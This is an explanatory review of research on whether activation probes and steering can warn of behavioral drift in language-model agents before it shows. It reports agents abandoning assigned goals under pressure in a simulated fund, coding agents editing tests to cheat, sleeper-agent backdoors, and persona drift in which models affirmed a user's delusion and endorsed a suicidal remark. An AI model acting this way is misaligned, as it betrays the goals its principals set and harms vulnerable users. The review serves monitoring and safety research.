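# Whether internal representation change precedes behavioral drift in language-model agents

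## What would it mean for an agent's internal state to change before its behavior?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal with tools. It can search files, run code, send email or trade shares, often for dozens of steps without anyone checking each one. Some agents depart from their instructions partway through a run, which is one complete attempt at a task. This is called behavioral drift. For example, a coding agent might edit a test that its code keeps failing, or an agent told to cut a portfolio's emissions might start buying oil stocks. Someone reading the agent's output learns of the drift only when it happens or later.

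Each word an agent outputs comes from a long calculation, and researchers can record the intermediate numbers. If those numbers form a recognizable pattern some time before the agent goes off course, a monitor could sound an alarm while stopping the agent would still help. Whether that works depends a good deal on what "before" means. People use the word for different claims, over time scales from a fraction of a sentence to dozens of tool calls.

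### The loop and the numbers inside it

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes the same loop and adds that developers often include a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations.

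*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the agent loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a list of stock prices or an error message. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning that has no effect on the outside world. Then it writes an action, such as an order to buy, and the environment returns a new observation. All of this is added to the context, the text that the model reads before it writes more. Leaving out the thoughts, the context at step t is (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), every observation and action so far. By the thirtieth step, the agent is reading twenty-nine steps of its own conduct along with its instructions, which matters for drift.

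The model takes in this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a vector for it, a list of several thousand numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this vector as a running total. At each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens, a second module adds the result of processing the token's own vector, and the sum passes to the next layer. The activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer, and its numbers are unlabeled.

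### Reading a direction and pushing on it

To find a recognizable pattern in activations, researchers usually start by gathering texts or runs that show a behavior and others that don't. They record the activations at a chosen layer, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a fixed vector v. In an invented example with three numbers instead of thousands, if the average activation is (3, 0, 2) when an agent is drifting and (1, 1, 0) when it is on task, the difference is (2, −1, 2). Dividing this vector by its length, 3, gives a direction of length one, v = (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

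The projection sₜ = hₜ · v measures how far a new activation hₜ lies along that direction. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. An activation of (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) gives 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, and one of (3, 0, 1.5) gives 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. A monitor can compute this single number at every token or once per step and track it through the run.

The contrasting examples used to build a direction need not include the failure itself. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents," models with a hidden harmful behavior that a trigger sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues could build a direction from a simple question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one version and no in the other. Projecting activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an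 AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the result to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

A linear probe gets its direction from training rather than averaging. Researchers label a set of activations, for instance by whether the agent's next action broke a rule. A training algorithm then adjusts one weight for each number in an activation, plus a constant, until the weighted sum predicts the labels with as few errors as possible. Because thousands of weights can memorize a small data set, researchers test the probe on runs left out of training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on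 random labels and compare the accuracy. If the probe reaches 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success is memorization. Belinkov notes that this check suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences; applying it to an agent's runs is harder still.

Belinkov also points out that the probe is trained after the model's training has ended. Even high probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

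Steering is the usual way to test whether a direction influences behavior. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, replacing h with h + αv, and observes the model's behavior. If cheating becomes more common when α is positive and rarer when α is negative, the direction has some causal influence on cheating. Any change of that size might disturb the model, so a careful experiment needs a comparison. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) compares against a random direction scaled to the same length.

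Steering can fail for geometric reasons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links some failures to overlap between the two groups of activations when they are projected onto the line between their averages. When the projections overlap, moving an activation along that line is less likely to change the behavior. Successful steering is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues caution, it may alter several features at once or produce the behavior through an unintended pathway.

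### Drift in a simulated hedge fund

Applying this to drift requires a way to measure drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it by putting models in charge of the portfolio of a fictional fund called Apex Capital. The instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and require the agent to reason out loud before each decision. At each step, which represents one trading quarter, the agent receives news, a budget and growth forecasts, and uses tools to look up emissions and to buy and sell stocks. The agent has to choose between the emissions goal and growth, because the low-emission stocks grow slowly. In one quarter, RUN, a stock that fits the emissions goal, has a growth forecast of 1.67% per quarter, while EOG, which doesn't fit it, has a forecast of 11%.

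The agent then comes under pressure, though no message orders it to change its goal. Pension funds send emails complaining about returns, news articles describe rivals that dropped green investing and prospered, and coworkers interrupt with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent gives way, further articles praise the new strategy.

The team scored each run by comparing the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks matching its assigned goal with the share in an undisturbed baseline run. If the baseline agent invests 80% that way and the pressured agent 60%, the drift score is 0.2. In a harder version, the agent must first pursue profit until the fund reaches a target, such as $5 billion in assets, and then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. For this version, the team also scored drift through inaction, which meant failing to sell the profitable stocks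 left over from the first phase.

All four models drifted in at least one condition. Under pressure, with the goal stated plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Insisting that the assigned goal was the only one reduced drift sharply. When the goal changed partway through, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 runs and showed only a little drift through inaction in the hardest conditions.

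Arike and colleagues then changed the context to find the cause. When they replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length, made up of one repeated token, the models drifted much less in nearly every case. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The models seem to have drifted more from copying the pattern of earlier turns than from losing track of a distant instruction. The team calls this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

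Those models are now history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the simulation with models from 2025, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept GPT-4o mini for reference. Their score describes each quarter separately, so an agent can recover:

drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when all of it is in the wrong ones. Under pressure alone, every newer model stayed at or near 0 for 30 quarters.

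The newer models were less robust when Menon and colleagues had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. After a handover from a run with a 32-quarter first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps; most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. The context for the pressure test came from a single GPT-4o mini run, so the exact ranking of models should be treated with some caution. Recovery also depended on the setting, as most models recovered after the handover in a simulated emergency room where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones.

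Some of this drift could have no internal precursor. With a less explicit prompt, GPT-5-mini also failed to adhere fully to its goal, apparently because the prompt did not make clear whether the budget included stocks the fund already held. An agent that misreads its instructions at the first step has not changed internally or in its behavior. Inherited drift is another special case, because the departure is already in the context before the new model generates any text. The interesting runs are those in which an agent follows its goal at first and departs from it later. Neither team tracked activations through such runs, and Arike and colleagues explicitly limited their claims to behavior.

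### What "precedes" can claim

The weakest claim is that the activation encodes an action the agent is about to take. To support it, researchers record activations before the first token of the action, train a probe to predict which action follows, and test it on new runs. The probe is almost guaranteed some success just before the action, because the model computes its next token from the activation at the current one, which must therefore contain the information in some form. An encoding result is more interesting the earlier the probe succeeds and the more it outperforms a guess from the task and the text so far.

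A predictive claim is more demanding. It requires that an internal shift at one step predict a departure in behavior several steps later, while the agent's behavior in between still looks fine. The evidence has to include runs that never go wrong, measured at comparable points. Contexts grow and errors accumulate over a run, so a measure that merely rises with run length will be high before any late failure, but equally high at the same stage of a healthy run. The prediction also has to hold with a rule chosen in advance, because anyone who already knows where a run failed can look back and find a bump in the curve.

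The causal claim is that the internal shift helps cause the behavioral departure. A shift can predict the departure without causing it. For example, a string of failed tests might raise the projection and, by a separate route, lead the agent to cheat. Researchers can test for causation by steering along the direction, or by removing the activation's component along it, and seeing whether the behavior changes. If removal changes nothing, that doesn't rule out causation, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Even when steering clearly changes behavior, researchers need to check the size of the push, because a large artificial shift can change behavior that the small natural shift would not.

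A warning system needs only the predictive claim, but preventing drift by holding an activation in place also requires the causal one. A single study can provide evidence for both. For example, in *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction from stories about everyday tasks going badly, tracked the projection of activations onto it during coding runs, and then steered along it to see whether cheating changed.

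### Tokens, actions and whole runs

Each of these claims also needs a time scale. The shortest is measured in tokens within a single reply. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies replies that fall into a repetition loop, a failure that starts at an identifiable token. On two of the three models, the typical alarm that fired came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. That is enough time for software to stop the reply or try again, but not for a person to read anything.

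Another interval lies between an observation and the action that follows it. For example, the agent has seen the failing test and is writing its thought, but has not yet issued the command. A monitor that fires here can block one tool call. Encoding claims apply most naturally to this interval, which may be very short if the model writes little reasoning before acting.

The slowest timescale is the steps of a run. In the coding experiments of Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, runs of one model that would end in cheating separated from the others about five turns before the cheat. A lead like that could give a supervisor time to step in. But a signal that comes first by some number of tokens may still come too late to be useful at the scale of steps. In the trading simulation, 64 quarters filled more than 90,000 tokens, counting everything the agent read. That is at least 1,400 tokens per quarter,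 so a lead of 200 tokens would span less than one step.

### One run, step by step

In this invented example, a trading agent has instructions to minimize emissions. A monitor computes one projection per quarter, just after the agent finishes reasoning and before it places an order. The right-hand column gives the drift score of Menon and colleagues for the same quarter.

| Quarter | Projection | Drift score |
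|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The monitor's threshold, set beforehand on other runs, is 2.0. The projection first reaches it in quarter 6, and that is the first alarm. Next comes the onset, the first step at which the departure is present in the output. Say the rule for drift is a score above 0.2. The onset is then quarter 8, and the lead time is 8 − 6 = 2 quarters. The alarm precedes the onset, which makes it a warning. (De Negri and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their warnings have negative leads.)

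Raising the threshold to 2.5 moves the first alarm to quarter 8 and cuts the lead from two quarters to zero. The projection is the same, but the alarm is now a detection, meaning one raised at or after the onset. The monitor reads the activation before the agent places its order, so the alarm might still be a warning if the lead is counted in tokens, and someone could cancel the order.

The onset can also change depending on who labels it. A stricter reader might date the drift from the small misaligned position in quarter 7, which would cut the original lead from two quarters to one without any change in the model or the monitor. Real drift often has a similarly unclear onset. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible on their own. In such runs, any lead time depends partly on which action the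 labeler chooses as the onset.

One run also can't show how often the monitor would give a false alarm. If five healthy runs had highest projections of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2, a threshold of 2.0 would flag one of them, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 would give an extra quarter of warning in the drifting run but raise the false-alarm rate to 40%.

If a second drifting run peaks at 1.8, the monitor misses it at a threshold of 2.0. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one drifting run and one healthy run, in which the drifting run has the higher peak projection. That is true of nine of the ten pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.9. The AUROC doesn't depend on when the peaks occur, so it would still be 0.9 if both drifting runs had peaked, and every alarm had sounded, after the money was spent.

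## Do hidden states encode an agent's next action before the model writes it?

Before an agent makes a tool call, its model may write several hundred tokens of reasoning about whether to make it. Researchers can often predict the choice from the model's activations before that reasoning begins, at least when the choice is simple. This is the encoding claim, the weakest of the three, and the evidence for it is now good. It is less clear how often the activations predict the choice better than the wording of the request would.

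### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model calls a tool or replies without one. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call, from Nvidia, pairs each of about 3,650 requests with a list of tools. In 57% of cases, the model should call one of them. In the rest, it should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The second benchmark comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and mixes requests that a listed tool can fulfill with requests that none can.

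The team let each model reason and act, then collected its activations at nine positions. The earliest was just before the first reasoning token, and the latest was the token right after the reasoning, where the reply or tool call begins. The others included the last reasoning token and points such as 5%, 10% and 75% of the way through the reasoning. For each position and sampled layer, the team trained a separate linear probe to predict whether the model would call a tool.

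Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. AUROC fell early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe's prediction matched that of the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the late prediction almost always matched what the model did. Two unrelated sets of predictions that each split 57 to 43, as When2Call's answer key does, would agree about half the time by chance. The disagreements, up to a fifth of cases, could be errors by the early probe or runs in which the reasoning changed the outcome, and the agreement figure doesn't separate the two. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same dip and recovery, with lower agreement early on.

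Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to the uncertainty that reasoning introduces. The next action may also be harder to read from the activations at that point. Early in its reasoning, a model often restates the request, and the activations at those tokens may mostly encode what is needed to write the next word. If so, a signal that fades partway through a run doesn't necessarily mean the agent is changing course.

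### Pushing the choice the other way

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, the team built a steering direction from the activations before reasoning, contrasting runs that ended in a tool call with runs that didn't. They then added or subtracted multiples of it on 100 held-out examples at a time. The percentages below give the share of examples where the model's choice flipped, in order of steering strength.

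| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

As a control, the team steered with an unrelated direction of similar size, which separates true from false in a logic benchmark. This flipped nothing in any setting, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

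The model's reasoning usually justified the action it was steered toward. In one case, the user asks to play the song "Baby Shark," but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. When steered toward a tool call, it notices the same mismatch but concludes that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered replies. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the replies in which steering had induced a call. In 53 of those, they found that the model had made up facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call.

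Steering the model against a tool call more often made it hesitate. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model reasoned at length about whether the city needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details. Many choices stayed the same despite the steering. In the 55 When2Call cases where Qwen3-4B still called the tool, its reasoning grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477.

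These flips are limited evidence about the early state. A strength of 12 adds twelve times the average difference between the two groups of runs, much more than the model would produce by itself. At a strength of 4, no flip rate exceeded 16%. The team also kept steering while the model reasoned, so the experiment shows that continued steering along the direction can influence the choice, but not that the state before reasoning settles it.

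Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, got a cleaner result with a smaller intervention. They used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, so that its first token is either a special marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply. They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ only in the verb. The model calls the tool when asked to "write" a function and answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. From these pairs they built a direction at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt. Adding this direction once, at its natural size, made the model call the tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call.

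They then applied the same direction in the middle of conversations from a telecom customer service benchmark, with up to 43 tools and 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context. Subtracting the direction suppressed 37% of the tool calls, and adding it produced a call at 70% of the points where the model would otherwise have written text. A random direction of the same length changed 1.5% and 0%, respectively. The direction therefore influences an agent's choices well into a run. But in these experiments the model computes its next token from that activation, so the lead time is close to zero. The causal evidence is strongest where there is the least warning, since flipping the choice took a much larger and longer intervention when a few hundred tokens of reasoning came in between.

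### Reading a route through a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe can read more than one action ahead, using GPT-OSS-20B in simple mazes on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with walls, the goal and the agent's position. The model reasons, then answers with one move (up, down, left or right). The next prompt shows the updated grid.

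The team recorded activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning and the first three after it, before the first move. They then used a small neural network to predict the next ten moves from either set. The network predicted all ten at once, because a network given its own earlier predictions might extend them into a plausible path. The score at N is the share of runs in which the first N moves are all correct. Random guessing among four directions scores 0.25^N, which is 25% for one move, about 6% for two and 0.1% for five.

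The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, and 41.5% of the time using activations from before it. Accuracy fell steeply with distance. At five, six and seven moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, with 7.3%, 5.0% and 3.8% of runs correct. On a test set of 300 runs, 7.3% is at most 22 runs, so the exact distance at which they became better is uncertain.

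Arghal and colleagues think that as the model reasons, its activations come to encode less about the maze's layout and more about the immediate move. A separate experiment supports this: when they trained probes to reconstruct the grid cell by cell, accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The set-up makes such a shift likely, because the early activations come at the end of a prompt that is mostly the maze, while the late ones follow text about which single move to make.

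Beating the random baseline of 0.25^N doesn't establish that the activations encode a five-move plan, because agents in mazes tend to keep going straight rather than move at random. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent repeats its previous move 65% of the time. A decoder that got the first move right 41.5% of the time and then predicted the same move four more times would get all five right with probability 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%. That is as good as the actual result, and it requires no information about a plan beyond the first move. The real rate of repetition may be lower, and the activations may well contain a rough route. The decoder's estimates of the number of moves were typically off by only one, which suggests that the activations contain some information about the distance.

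The team also tried to change the agent's move by copying activations from one run into another, using pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers always did. In this case, a probe could read information from a single layer, but changing that layer alone did not steer the agent.

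### Answers that come before the reasoning

Research on early decoding has focused more on answers to questions than on actions. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) give the example of a multiple-choice question about whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit bone or break it down. Llama-3.1-8B writes an explanation, then picks a letter. A reader can infer the letter once the explanation mentions breaking down bone. Ashok and May asked whether a linear probe could predict the letter from the last token of the prompt, before the explanation began.

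The probe beat chance on all eight of their multiple-choice datasets. It predicted the model's eventual answer 88% of the time on a set of school science questions, but was much less reliable on some others. They therefore used a separate set of examples to choose a confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. When the probe's confidence exceeded that threshold, the system returned its prediction and skipped the explanation. Otherwise, the model carried on as usual. Over 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points.

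Ashok and May also call their probes an early warning system, because the same method can predict whether a model will decline to answer. The probe was confident enough to make a prediction in 83% of cases in a set of malicious and harmless requests, but in only 44% and 15% of cases in two sets that included unanswerable questions. Its predictions also got worse as the model's replies got longer, which is discouraging for its use with agents. A probe they trained to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong did little better than chance.

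In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the signal throughout the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and combine them, did better. The results may differ from those of the tool-call study because Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a new probe for each of nine fixed positions, whereas Boppana and colleagues wanted one that works anywhere in a long text. A monitor for an agent also needs to work at any position.

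The researchers compared the probe with another language model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe started far ahead. For 215 of 522 questions, it was at least 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the first step onward. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved together. The gap between their rates of improvement for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227.

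The comparison was somewhat unequal because the team let the text reader reply that no answer was apparent yet, to discourage it from solving the question itself. On an easy recall question, a capable model could often have guessed the final answer from the question alone. The gap therefore shows that the reasoning reveals the answer late, but not how much the activations add to a good guess.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at changes of mind, the closest thing in these experiments to drift. They marked each place where the probe's confidence in its leading answer changed by 20% between two reasoning steps, and each place where the text contained a reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realization. If internal change comes first, the probe shifts should tend to precede the changes in the text. DeepSeek-R1 showed this pattern on the easier questions, where reconsiderations were twice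 as common in the ten steps after a probe shift as elsewhere. The pattern disappeared on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS-120B it reversed, with the text tending to change before the probe. The results also depended heavily on the window size and the threshold, and the team concluded that there was no consistent order.

Other work also suggests that models encode answers early when questions are easy or binary. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe for yes-or-no answers that reads activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", with the order of the options shuffled so that the probe can't rely on the option letter. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which reviews this research, treats early encoding as an established result. It cites an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks for a probe at that position, and steering that flipped more than half of the answers.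 Arithmetic may be different. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test on grade-school math problems in which the experimenters stopped two Qwen 2.5 models partway through and demanded an answer. When stopped early, the models gave the correct answer less than 5% of the time. This tests behavior, not activations, but it suggests that when an answer takes several steps to work out, there may be nothing to decode at the start.

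### What the prompt gives away

A probe that reads activations at the end of a prompt may predict the next action only by detecting what the request is about. If a user asks for the weather in Quintana Roo and the available tools include a weather tool, the text alone is enough to predict the call. Because a model computes its activations from the text, the practical test is whether a probe predicts the action more accurately than a predictor given only the text.

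Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, made this comparison for tool choice. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations over a few example requests. They assigned each new request to the tool whose average was most similar to the request's activations. On BFCL, this identified the right tool for 58% to 82% of requests, depending on the model. A small text encoder, which turns the request into a vector without access to the model, got 87%. On a harder benchmark, where the candidate tools are all similar, the activations got 43% to 77% and the text encoder 75%.

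They also devised a test that a predictor can't pass using the request alone. Reordering the list of tools sometimes changes which tool a model picks for the same request. In those cases, a predictor that uses only the request and the set of tools will name the two picks equally often. For Gemma 3 4B, predictions from the activations matched the pick for the current order 172 times and the pick for the other order 75 times, so the activations contained some information about the model's own choice. For Qwen 3 4B, the predictions matched each pick 76 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the split was 92 to 80, which fell short of the standard the team had set in advance.

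Another of their warning signals turned out to depend largely on the tool list. The model was more likely to call the wrong tool when a request's activations were about equally close to the averages for two tools, and this signal predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. But nearly all the errors came from lists in which at least two tools had example requests. Checking only whether a list had this property, without using the model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the activation signal scored between 0.51 and 0.63, not much better than chance.

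Elsewhere the activations do add something, by an amount that depends on what the probe has to predict:

- *Why2Speak* (2026), which concerns models that decide whether to intervene, reports that probes beat a simple word-based classifier only modestly before the reasoning and substantially after it.
- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points at predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. For whether an answer would be correct, the gain over the best text-based predictor was about 3 points or less.
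- *Structured but Silent* (2026) covers 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes identified the kind of capability each request called for 79% of the time, against about 62% for text-based classifiers.

The second result is consistent with Ashok and May's failure to predict wrong answers. Refusing is the model's own behavior, so the activations must encode it at some point, whereas the correctness of an answer depends on facts about the world that the model may have no information about.

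Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a text-only predictor. Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, and in one part of their BFCL set, none of the tools suits the request. A text classifier that checked whether the request matched a tool might do very well on both. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.95 before reasoning shows that the choice can be predicted early, but not that predicting it requires the activations. The steering results don't show this either, because a direction can influence a choice that was already obvious from the prompt.

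### From the next action to drift

Probes can read a tool call a few hundred tokens ahead, and without that result there would be little reason to look for signs of drift several steps ahead. But nearly all of these experiments concern ordinary choices within a single step, where the model already has the information it needs. In a long run, the decisive information often arrives later. A trading agent's activations in the third quarter can't encode a response to the angry email from a pension fund that arrives in the sixth. At most they could encode a readiness to give in to such pressure, which is a different thing to look for. The maze study does cover later steps, but the whole maze is visible from the start and nothing unexpected happens.

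These probes may also miss drift because they predict only which tool an agent will call. In the trading simulation, an agent uses the same tool to buy a stock that fits its goal as to buy one that doesn't. A coding agent can use the same editing tool to fix a bug or to weaken a test. These actions differ in the tool's arguments, such as the name of the stock or file, so predicting the tool doesn't distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues could switch the tool a model called, but they failed to control the value of an argument.

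*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) comes closer to a warning of bad behavior. It uses probes on the activations just before the model's reasoning to predict whether the model will defend a hinted answer, with or without acknowledging the hint. The prediction still covers only a single reply, and the hint is already in the prompt.

A probe can also read the agent's situation correctly without predicting what the agent will do. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needed a tool, which they defined as failing the task without one. The AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Although this information was in their activations, the models often called tools they didn't need. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Similarly, a probe used to study drift could correctly detect that buying oil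 stocks would violate the agent's instructions, but give the same reading whether the agent is about to buy them or refuse.

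## Do activation projections shift before a conversation turns harmful?

A model's readiness to give in to pressure isn't tied to one upcoming action, so researchers need a more general signal than one that predicts the next tool call. One candidate is how far the model has moved from its usual character. Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but the same models can play a pirate or a demon, and in some harmful conversations the model seems to have taken on another character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in the model's activations that tracks this change. The projection onto that direction falls in the kinds of conversations that turn harmful, but it is much less certain that it falls early enough to serve as a warning.

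### Building the axis

The team used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and demon, each with five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation). Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. Another language model judged whether each reply was in character. The team then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the replies that passed, which gave one role vector per character.

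The team also collected answers to the same questions from the model as itself, with a neutral prompt or none. The Assistant Axis is a difference between averages:

v = mean activation of the default replies − mean of the role vectors

A high projection means that the model's state resembles its default one. A low projection means that it resembles the average character.

Lu and colleagues found nearly the same direction in a separate analysis, which looked for the line along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, this line ran from roles like evaluator and consultant to roles like bard and ghost, and the default assistant sat close to one extreme. As expected, steering along the axis also changed the identity a model claimed. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the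 assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

### Which conversations drift

To see how the projection moves over time, Lu and colleagues had other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) play the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains, with up to 15 turns per conversation. In coding and writing help, the projection fell slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. It fell much further when the simulated user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. This happened with all three models tested and all three simulated users, none of which had instructions to break the model's safeguards.

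In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, and its activation projection fell as the user kept rejecting the hedges. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another case, Llama grew closer to a distressed user over many turns, then endorsed a remark it should have recognized as suicidal.

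In these cases, the projection fell at the same time as the replies got worse. Each reading is an average over the tokens of a reply, so it can't be computed until the model has written the reply. To give a warning between turns, the projection has to be low at least one turn before the harm.

The stability in coding may not hold for agents, which often run much longer than 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mostly in their tone and how they presented themselves. The benchmark measures what models write, so it doesn't show whether their projections also fell.

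### From one turn to the next

In one large test, Lu and colleagues measured projections before making any harmful requests. They generated 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions, and recorded the projection of each first reply. They then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful requests, such as one for advice on ransomware attacks, and measured how often the second reply was harmful.

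The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which means the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm rate. Using the projection to estimate the harm rate would typically reduce the error by only 8% to 15% compared with guessing the average every time. If both quantities followed bell curves, then in about 63% to 67% of randomly chosen pairs, the projection further from the assistant end would go with the higher harm rate, compared with 50% by chance. Predicting whether a single reply will be harmful is harder than predicting these harm rates, each of which is an average over 440 requests.

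Part of the unexplained variation comes from which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful replies more often. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default and provides little information about which character it has adopted. Harmful replies were very rare at the assistant end, so a high projection is fairly reassuring. A low projection could mean a dangerous character or a harmless one, so a monitor that flagged every low projection would also interrupt a lot of harmless storytelling.

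The role prompt also complicates the timing because it stays in the context throughout. An instruction to play a demon could lower the first projection and make the second reply more harmful, even if neither affects the other. A person who read the prompt would have had the same warning. The model is also already speaking in character in the first reply, so the projection comes before the harmful answer in this test but not before the visible change of character.

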